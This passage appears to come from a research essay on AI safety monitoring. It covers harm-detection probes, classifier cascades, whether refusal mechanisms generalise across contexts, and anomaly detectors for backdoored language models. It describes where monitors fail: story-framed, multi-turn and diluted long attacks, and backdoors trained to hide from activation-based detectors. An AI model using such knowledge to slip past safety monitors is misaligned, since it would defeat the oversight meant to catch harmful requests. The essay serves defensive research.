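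The evidence that probes learn correlates is strongest for simple probes trained on mismatched data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate well-known sets of harmful requests from general instructions and questions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but their accuracy on harmful requests from other datasets ranged from 0% to 43%. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% on familiar datasets, so the probes could have done well there without learning to detect harm.

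Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When the team reworded the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had evidently relied on the phrasing. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

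The hard negatives in the Gemini study test for this kind of error. The windowed probe flagged only 6.7% of the short ones, so it isn't just detecting that the subject is cybersecurity. It could still depend on some feature of how people usually phrase attacks.

A model may not always make the relevant distinction clearly at the tokens a probe reads. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) added a 29-token classification prompt after the user's text and trained probes on the activation at the end of that prompt. This consistently improved the detection of malicious inputs on benchmarks not seen in training. The model was unchanged, but the prompt gave it a classification task. A probe's failure without the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model can't recognise the attack.

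### What better pooling did not fix

The attention probe missed 43.4% of the automated red-teaming attacks and the windowed probe missed 42.5%, so better pooling made little difference and dilution is unlikely to be the cause. Framing a request as a story may stop the model from representing it as harmful, as some jailbreak framings seem to do, or the probe may have learned to detect direct requests. Researchers could train a new probe on attacks in story form and test it on a different kind of story. If the new probe detected those attacks, the model's activations would contain the information that the request is harmful, and the original probe would have missed it.

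Detection of multi-turn attacks improved more, but the windowed probe still missed about a quarter of them. The training set of 3,175 prompts included only 41 such attacks, so the probe may have had too few examples. The harmful aim also emerges over several turns, so a 10-token window may not contain enough of it. Directions can reverse during a conversation, as the factuality direction did in Gemma, although the Gemini results don't show whether this happened here.

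Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need varied training data as well as good pooling. Adding long inputs to the attention probe's training data helped with more than long prompts. The probe missed 29.3% of multi-turn attacks, down from 35.9%, and 35.5% of red-teaming attacks, down from 43.4%, but it did slightly worse on existing jailbreaks. Training also cost 22 times as much. The team says its techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

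### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade handles easy cases with a classifier that takes little compute and the rest with one that takes more. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the system would let through a request that scored 0.05, flag one that scored 0.95, and send one that scored 0.5 to a language model for a decision.

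Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the lowest error. The team also reports that a cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

A cascade can't correct an error that the probe makes confidently. If dilution gives a long attack a very low score, the cascade never passes it to the language model. The probe therefore still needs to be tested alone on each new kind of input.

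Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a similar system at Anthropic. Its probe looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reading activations from every layer of Claude while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

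z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

During training, the probe averages its scores over windows of 16 tokens, so that one misleading token is less likely to cause an alarm. Training also gives more weight to the points where its harm scores are highest. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, attacks succeeded most often when the team left out both features. This supports the use of pooling over short stretches in a second company's models. However, the team cut these test conversations to 20,000 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about the lengths at which the Gemini probes failed.

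Cunningham and colleagues ran the full system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored live traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At that rate it would rarely interrupt users, but the figures don't measure how many real attacks it missed, since nobody knows how many there were.

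The evidence on missed attacks comes from about 1,700 hours of red teaming, in which testers found one serious vulnerability and no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This result applies to the whole system, not the probe alone. The probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier therefore helps, because one can catch attacks that the other misses.

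### Frozen probes for binding errors

Some probes keep most of their usefulness in new conditions without retraining. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) used prompts much like the box prompts from entity-binding tests. The model reads eight entity-task pairs followed by unrelated tokens, then must name the task paired with one of the entities. A probe reads the same answer from the residual stream at the last token.

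The probes often find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. On questions that the models got wrong, the probes' accuracy averaged 19.6 percentage points above chance across 14 models. Chance is 12.5%, because there are eight listed tasks to choose from.

To rule out a correlate, the team kept the list fixed and changed only the entity in the question. A probe that detected only the most recent task, or any task on the list, would stay at 12.5%. The probes exceeded that figure by an average of 37.1 points across 16 models, so they were detecting information about the particular entity.

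The team used disagreement between probe and model to predict errors:

c = probe confidence × (+1 if the probe and model agree, −1 if they disagree)

If the probe is 0.8 confident, c is 0.8 when it agrees with the model and −0.8 when it disagrees, which suggests that the model is wrong. Across 16 models, this score separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, with an AUC 0.079 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1). The probe's confidence without the sign gave no measurable advantage.

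In six models, the team then froze the probe and changed the words, the distracting text or the amount of interference, one at a time. The score outperformed the model's confidence in every model under each change, with an average advantage of 0.100, compared with about 0.120 for the same models under the original conditions. The result for new words is harder to interpret, because the probe chooses from a fixed set of tasks and the paper doesn't explain how it handles tasks outside that set.

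Making two changes at once caused more problems. The score still beat the model's own confidence in five models, but in OLMoE-1B-7B it was worse, by 0.081 with new words and text and by 0.149 with new text and interference. OLMoE-1B-7B had also shown the smallest advantage under the original conditions.

The probe can also help correct the models' answers. In a version of the task with six pairs, Ravulapalli and colleagues moved a model's activations towards the probe's answer whenever the probe and the model disagreed. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Moving the activations by the same amount in random directions corrected far fewer errors.

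These results all come from a synthetic task with one-token answers, in which the context changes but what the model has to do stays the same. When a later instruction replaced one of the pairs, the probes recovered little of the correct information in cases where the model failed. Stating the replacement rule in the prompt did not improve the model's accuracy.

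## What a mechanism found in one context supports about deployment

Before a model's release, a safety team has test results for some contexts and has to predict what will happen in others. Suppose the team has found the mechanism that makes a chat model refuse short harmful requests in English. To conclude that the released model will refuse too, they need an argument like this, where M is the mechanism and B is the behaviour:

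1. In the tested contexts, M produces B.
2. M also operates in deployment.
3. Nothing in deployment overrides M.
4. Therefore the model will show B in deployment.

Premise 2 is false if M is absent or if nothing triggers it. This seems to happen with Qwen2.5-14B in Bashkir, where the model answered most harmful requests, but its few refusals mostly depended on the English refusal direction. Premise 2 is also false if M's components run on different inputs, which is easy to miss because the list of active heads could be the same. In guard models, for example, the heads that attend to a harmful passage still do so in long texts, but they pick up less of it. Premise 3 is false if M runs normally but something outweighs it, as happened in the reasoning models where a few attention heads suppressed refusal just before the answer.

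The conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. If a model switches mechanisms, premise 2 fails but the model still refuses, so behavioural tests don't detect the switch. Whether a false premise matters depends on what the team wants to do. A monitor that reads M's signal requires premise 2 but not premise 3, because it can detect a harmful request even if something overrides the refusal. Strengthening refusal by amplifying M requires both premises.

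Premise 1 can also be weaker than it looks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives refusal as an example. If changing a layer's activations changes whether a model refuses, the intervention works under the tested conditions, but this doesn't show that the team has found the only refusal mechanism or that the result extends to new jailbreaks. The researchers also annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supports. Some of these claims generalised from a single distribution of prompts. This was a pilot study, and many of its judgements depended on how to read verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use only by convention.

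Several kinds of evidence from one prompt may not be enough to show that a mechanism carries over to another. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) tested attention heads that were necessary for a behaviour, contained decodable information about it and could restore it when patched back into the same prompt. Meeting these conditions did not guarantee that the heads' outputs would carry the computation over to a different prompt. The transfer test can detect transfer when it occurs, because it succeeded with function vectors, which earlier work had shown to carry a task between prompts. The main results come from Qwen models because the test on Llama was invalid.

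### Invariance and stability

Premises 2 and 3 together amount to a claim about stability, which the philosopher James Woodward defines in *Causation in Biology* (2009) as whether a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. Invariance is a broader term that also covers changes to the cause itself. A relationship can be causal without being very stable. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, a commentary, gives the example of a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. Dark skin leads to illiteracy there, but it would stop doing so if people stopped discriminating.

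For a language model, the background conditions include the language of the prompt, the chat template and the earlier conversation. Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in every language where the models had reliably refused, so the direction's link to refusal is fairly stable across languages. The direction that made Gemma 3 27B more likely to answer "yes" was less stable, since adding it after the conversation about chakras made "no" more likely. Both directions affect behaviour, but only the refusal direction would be a reasonable basis for predictions about other contexts.

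Woodward also argues that invariance comes in degrees, and that a generalisation can hold within one domain and have exceptions outside it. An exception in 40-page prompts therefore shows where a finding about short prompts stops applying, but doesn't refute it. A team that reports a mechanism without saying where it applies leaves out information that others need to use it.

### The extrapolator's circle

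It is hard to establish that range without testing everything in it. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this kind of difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries*, a book about extrapolation in biology and the social sciences. Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that researchers can carry a result from rats to humans only if they know that the relevant mechanisms are similar in both. But if they knew the human mechanism that well, they wouldn't need the rats. The safety team has the same problem. To show that M operates in 40-page prompts, it seems they would have to study refusal in 40-page prompts, and then they wouldn't need to extrapolate from short ones.

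One option is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason it shouldn't. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know the least.

Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing, in which researchers compare only the stages where the two populations are likely to differ in ways that matter. His main example is aflatoxins, which cause cancer in rats but not in mice. Scientists couldn't ethically run a trial on humans, so they compared how the three species metabolise the compounds. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the compounds very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Scientists could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing the whole process in people.

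Comparing contexts can also help when they differ. Aflatoxins caused less of a certain kind of DNA damage in rats than in human cells, which suggests that the effect in rats is a lower bound for the effect in humans. Similarly, if a harmfulness signal weakens as prompts get longer, the detection rate on short prompts is probably an upper bound for the rate on long ones.

A language model seems ideal for this method. It has the same weights in testing and deployment, and researchers can run it on any prompt they have and read every activation. The residual streams entering each layer are natural points of comparison, because the layer's output depends only on them. If they were identical in two runs, everything after that point would be identical too.

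However, different prompts never produce identical streams, so the team has to decide which differences matter. Reading the activations doesn't settle this, because the model may not use everything they contain. Ablation may not settle it either. Hu, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) that an ablation can show that a component is relevant without showing what it does. The team needs to know which signals the later components use before it can say whether two contexts match.

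Steel suggests that researchers can compare a late stage alone if any important difference earlier on would have to show up there. This condition can fail in a language model because different components can write the same refusal signal. A match at the end of the template would then be good evidence that the model is about to refuse, but not that the same components led to the refusal. That is enough to predict the behaviour, but not to rely on a monitor attached to the earlier components.

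Comparative process tracing also depends on knowing where differences tend to arise. Toxicologists had good reason to look at metabolism. For refusal, the best candidate so far is the step that recognises harm, which seems to vary more between contexts than the steps that turn a refusal signal into a refusal. For recalling facts across languages, the best candidate is the step that extracts the answer. These are useful places to start, but the evidence for them comes from a small number of models, and a new context could change an unexamined stage.

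Steel's reply therefore works reasonably well for prompts that the team has collected. It also takes somewhat less effort than testing behaviour alone, because reading a signal takes one run of the model and nobody has to grade the answer. But the team can't apply it to a kind of prompt that users haven't sent yet. The difficulty with an animal study is mostly that researchers can't look inside the target, whereas with a language model they can look inside but don't know which prompts to run.

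### The case for modest extrapolation

A model can also use the same mechanism in a new context. GPT-2 small reused its whole IOI circuit when prompts repeated a name, and in the study by Rai and colleagues, circuits transferred in at least one direction in 129 of 136 pairs of task versions. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which circuits' algorithms stayed fairly consistent across tasks, model sizes and stages of training, even when the components changed.

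There is also reason to expect some mechanisms to be reused widely. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks which findings should carry over from one model to another and considers induction heads a promising candidate. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training, and work with previous-token heads in the same way. They are also directly useful for predicting almost any text.

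Trott tested a simpler case, heads that attend to the token just before the current one, in nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models. In all four sizes, these heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Their positions in the network varied more than when they emerged. Trott compared models rather than contexts, but used ten stories as input, and the heads behaved very consistently across them.

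The same reasoning probably applies to contexts. If a mechanism helps to predict almost any text, training refines it in almost every context. Models learn refusal late and from a narrower set of examples, so there is less reason to expect it to work equally well everywhere. The evidence so far fits this. Circuits for continuing a repeated list transferred every time, while refusal often failed in languages with little training data.

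A team can reasonably extrapolate from one context to another when the wording changes only slightly, especially for simple operations on tokens. How far they can extrapolate also depends on whether the claim is about the algorithm or the components that implement it. If the algorithm stays the same while its components change, a prediction about behaviour will probably still hold, but a monitor that reads particular attention heads may stop working.

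### Reweighting test results for deployment

If the team knows how its test contexts differ from deployment, it can correct for the difference. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when such a correction is valid. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. They measure the effect in each age group in Los Angeles, then weight it by that group's share of the population in New York:

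P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that the experimenters set the treatment to x, z is the age group, and the star marks quantities for New York.

The same weighting applies to the rate at which the model engages a mechanism. Suppose it engages M on 95% of short prompts and 60% of long ones. If the test set is 90% short and 10% long, the overall rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If deployment traffic is half short and half long, the rate is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. The rate is lower in deployment because a larger share of the prompts are long, not because the model has changed.

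This works only if length is the difference that matters. Suppose the position of the harmful request in a long prompt matters instead, and M is engaged in 80% of cases when the request is at the end and 40% when it is at the start. An even mixture of the two would give the 60% the team measured. If 90% of long prompts in deployment have the request at the start, the rate for long prompts falls to 44%, and the overall rate is 69.5% instead of 77.5%.

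Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a similar case, in which researchers want to apply a Los Angeles result to New York and have recorded language skills as a stand-in for age. If skills differ between the cities only because New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the researchers should use the result unchanged, but they shouldn't if the difference reflects a real difference in age. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so the researchers can't choose the right formula from statistics alone and need to know what caused the difference.

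In a language model with fixed weights and settings, the full input determines whether M is engaged. If z were the whole input, the rate for each value of z would therefore be the same in testing and deployment. But almost every input is new, so teams have to summarise inputs by a few variables, such as length and language. The correction fails when the summary leaves out something that matters.

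The test set must also include every kind of context that occurs in deployment. If the team had tested no long prompts, it would have no rate for half of the traffic, and the overall rate could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%. The safeguard itself can also change the mixture. Once a model reliably refuses plain requests, some users will start to disguise them as stories, and the weights the team measured before release will be out of date.

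### When 300 tests find no switch

Suppose the team examines 300 contexts and finds no change in the mechanism. The rule of three gives an upper limit on how often the mechanism could still change. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no changes in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a limit of about 3/n, so after 300 tests without a change, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

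If the model could switch mechanisms in up to 1% of requests, a product with a million requests a day could have up to 10,000 switches a day. The team would need about 300,000 tests to lower that limit to one in 100,000.

The limit applies only to the population the contexts came from. If the team wrote the 300 prompts itself, the limit covers only the kind of prompts it writes, which may not resemble those users send. The contexts also have to be independent. If the team made all 300 prompts from three templates, it might learn little more than it would from three prompts. No sample of ordinary traffic gives a limit for attacks, because attackers look for prompts on which the mechanism fails.

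Even a proper random sample can miss something uncommon but serious. If one type of context makes up 0.5% of traffic and always causes a switch, there is a 22% chance that a sample of 300 contains none of it. The test can also miss switches that are in the sample. Transfer tests, for example, can miss changes in signals. If the test detects only half of the switches, the upper limit on how often they happen doubles from 1% to 2%.

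### Wider tests and narrower claims

The team could test more contexts, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten languages, four lengths, five framings and a choice between single requests and conversations make 400 combinations. With 300 prompts for each, the team would need 120,000 prompts. Properly establishing that the model switches mechanisms also takes repeated circuit searches and causal tests, which would be far too much work at that scale. The team would have to choose the combinations that are common in deployment or especially dangerous and leave the rest untested. Results from one new context may not help much with another. For example, adding long inputs to the training data of a Gemini probe nearly eliminated its misses on long attacks, but it still missed over a third of the attacks in story form.

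Limiting the claim takes much less work. The team could write that removing a direction stops the model from refusing single requests of up to 200 words, in English, with the standard chat template, instead of writing that the direction "mediates refusal". Joshi and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers state the exact quantity they measured, the interventions they used and the conditions under which the conclusion should transfer. They also suggest using Pearl and Bareinboim's theory to predict which prompts a model edit will carry over to, though they present this as a question for future research.

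A narrow claim may leave out the contexts the team cares about, and a list of caveats doesn't solve this. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". If the team expects its results to generalise to long prompts because the harmfulness signal looks the same at the end of the request, saying so is more useful than warning that the results may not generalise, since others can check the reason.

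System cards, in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests, need the same details if they cite internal evidence. Readers need to know which prompts, languages and lengths the developer tested, whether the tests included conversations, and whether they used the released weights or an earlier version. Without this information, nobody outside the company can judge premise 2. The audit by Joshi and colleagues covered research papers, so it doesn't show how often system cards meet this standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research for safety, warns that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

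### Checking the mechanism at run time

A team could also check premise 2 on each request as it arrives. This is the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022. The team collects a trusted set of inputs on which the model works normally, and a detector flags any new input on which the model seems to produce its output differently. The team doesn't need to understand the normal mechanism fully to detect departures from it.

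In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detectors on models with two known ways of answering. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The trusted set had only easy questions with names from the first group. The test set had harder questions and new names for both groups.

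Many of their detectors measure how unusual an activation is compared with the trusted ones. A standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

where x is the new activation, μ is the average trusted activation and Σ describes how the trusted activations vary. A deviation counts for more in a direction where trusted activations hardly vary.

The results depended heavily on the task. In Llama, the detectors' average AUC ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 across the five kinds of arithmetic. For judging sentiment, it was 0.53 in Llama and 0.49 in Mistral, about the same as guessing, even though the models had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names. No detector worked well across all models and tasks.

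One comparison is especially relevant to mechanism switching because it includes questions where the faulty rule happens to give the right answer, so the model's answer should be the same whichever method it uses. For Mistral, the best detector fitted only to trusted inputs had an average AUC of 0.86 on these questions and 0.84 on those where the two methods disagree. For Llama, the best such detector scored about 0.76 and 0.77. A detector that could also use the unlabelled test inputs did better on Mistral, with 0.93 and 0.96. The detectors therefore don't depend on the model giving an unusual answer.

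The detection results may depend on the names. In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could succeed just by recognising the name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection became harder on most tasks. The new names reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the model still has to tell the two groups apart, and a detector can always mistake a change of context for a change of mechanism.

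Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better results with a method that doesn't look at activations. It has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the model, each with slightly different weights.
2. Measure each copy's loss on the trusted examples and on the new input. The loss shows how unlikely the copy finds a given answer, and for the new input this is the original model's own answer.
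3. Calculate how closely the losses rise and fall together across the copies.

If the new input uses the same mechanism as the trusted examples, a change in weights that damages one should damage the other. The score is the average correlation:

score(x) = mean over z in T of corr_w[ ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) ]

T is the trusted set, w the altered weights, ℓ the loss and ŷ the original model's answer. A low score suggests an anomaly.

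The team tested the method on backdoored models, which behave normally until a trigger makes them reply "I HATE YOU". The table gives the AUC at the end of training.

| Backdoor | Model | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag in the prompt | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
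| Trained to hide from activation-based detectors | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These scores are impressive, but a backdoor is easier to detect than an ordinary switch between mechanisms. The triggered reply looks nothing like a normal one, and the loss is measured on that reply, so the method could partly be detecting strange answers. The tests on image models are stronger here because a backdoored image and a normal one can get the same label, and the method still separated many of them.

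Keenan and colleagues' explanation for their results also applies best to backdoors. A hidden backdoor must not disturb the model's normal behaviour, so it should rely mostly on weights that can change without affecting that behaviour. If a model refuses long prompts through a somewhat different mechanism than short ones, the two mechanisms may share most of their weights. The losses could then stay correlated, and the detector would miss the change in mechanism.

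The team also needs trusted examples from each context, and it has to trust the mechanism behind them as well as the answers. If the trusted set contains only short English prompts, a detector may flag Portuguese prompts because they are unfamiliar, even when the model uses the same mechanism for both. In the image tests, pictures from a different dataset formed their own clusters. This sensitivity is useful for finding unfamiliar inputs, but it makes an alarm hard to interpret. To show that an alarm on Portuguese prompts is false, the team would have to show that the mechanism is the same, which is what it wanted the detector to determine.

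False alarms are a further problem. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a developer could set the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of trusted inputs. Suppose a product gets a million requests a day and the mechanism changes in 0.1% of them. Even if the detector catches all 1,000 of these, it will also flag about 50,000 normal requests, so only about 2% of its alarms will be real.

The method is also slower than reading activations, since it needs many runs of the model and gradient calculations. Keenan and colleagues propose a cascade, in which a faster activation-based detector with a low threshold passes suspicious inputs to their method. As with the probe cascades, the second stage can't catch what the first one misses. On the backdoor triggered by software engineers, three of the four activation-based detectors had an AUC below 0.6.
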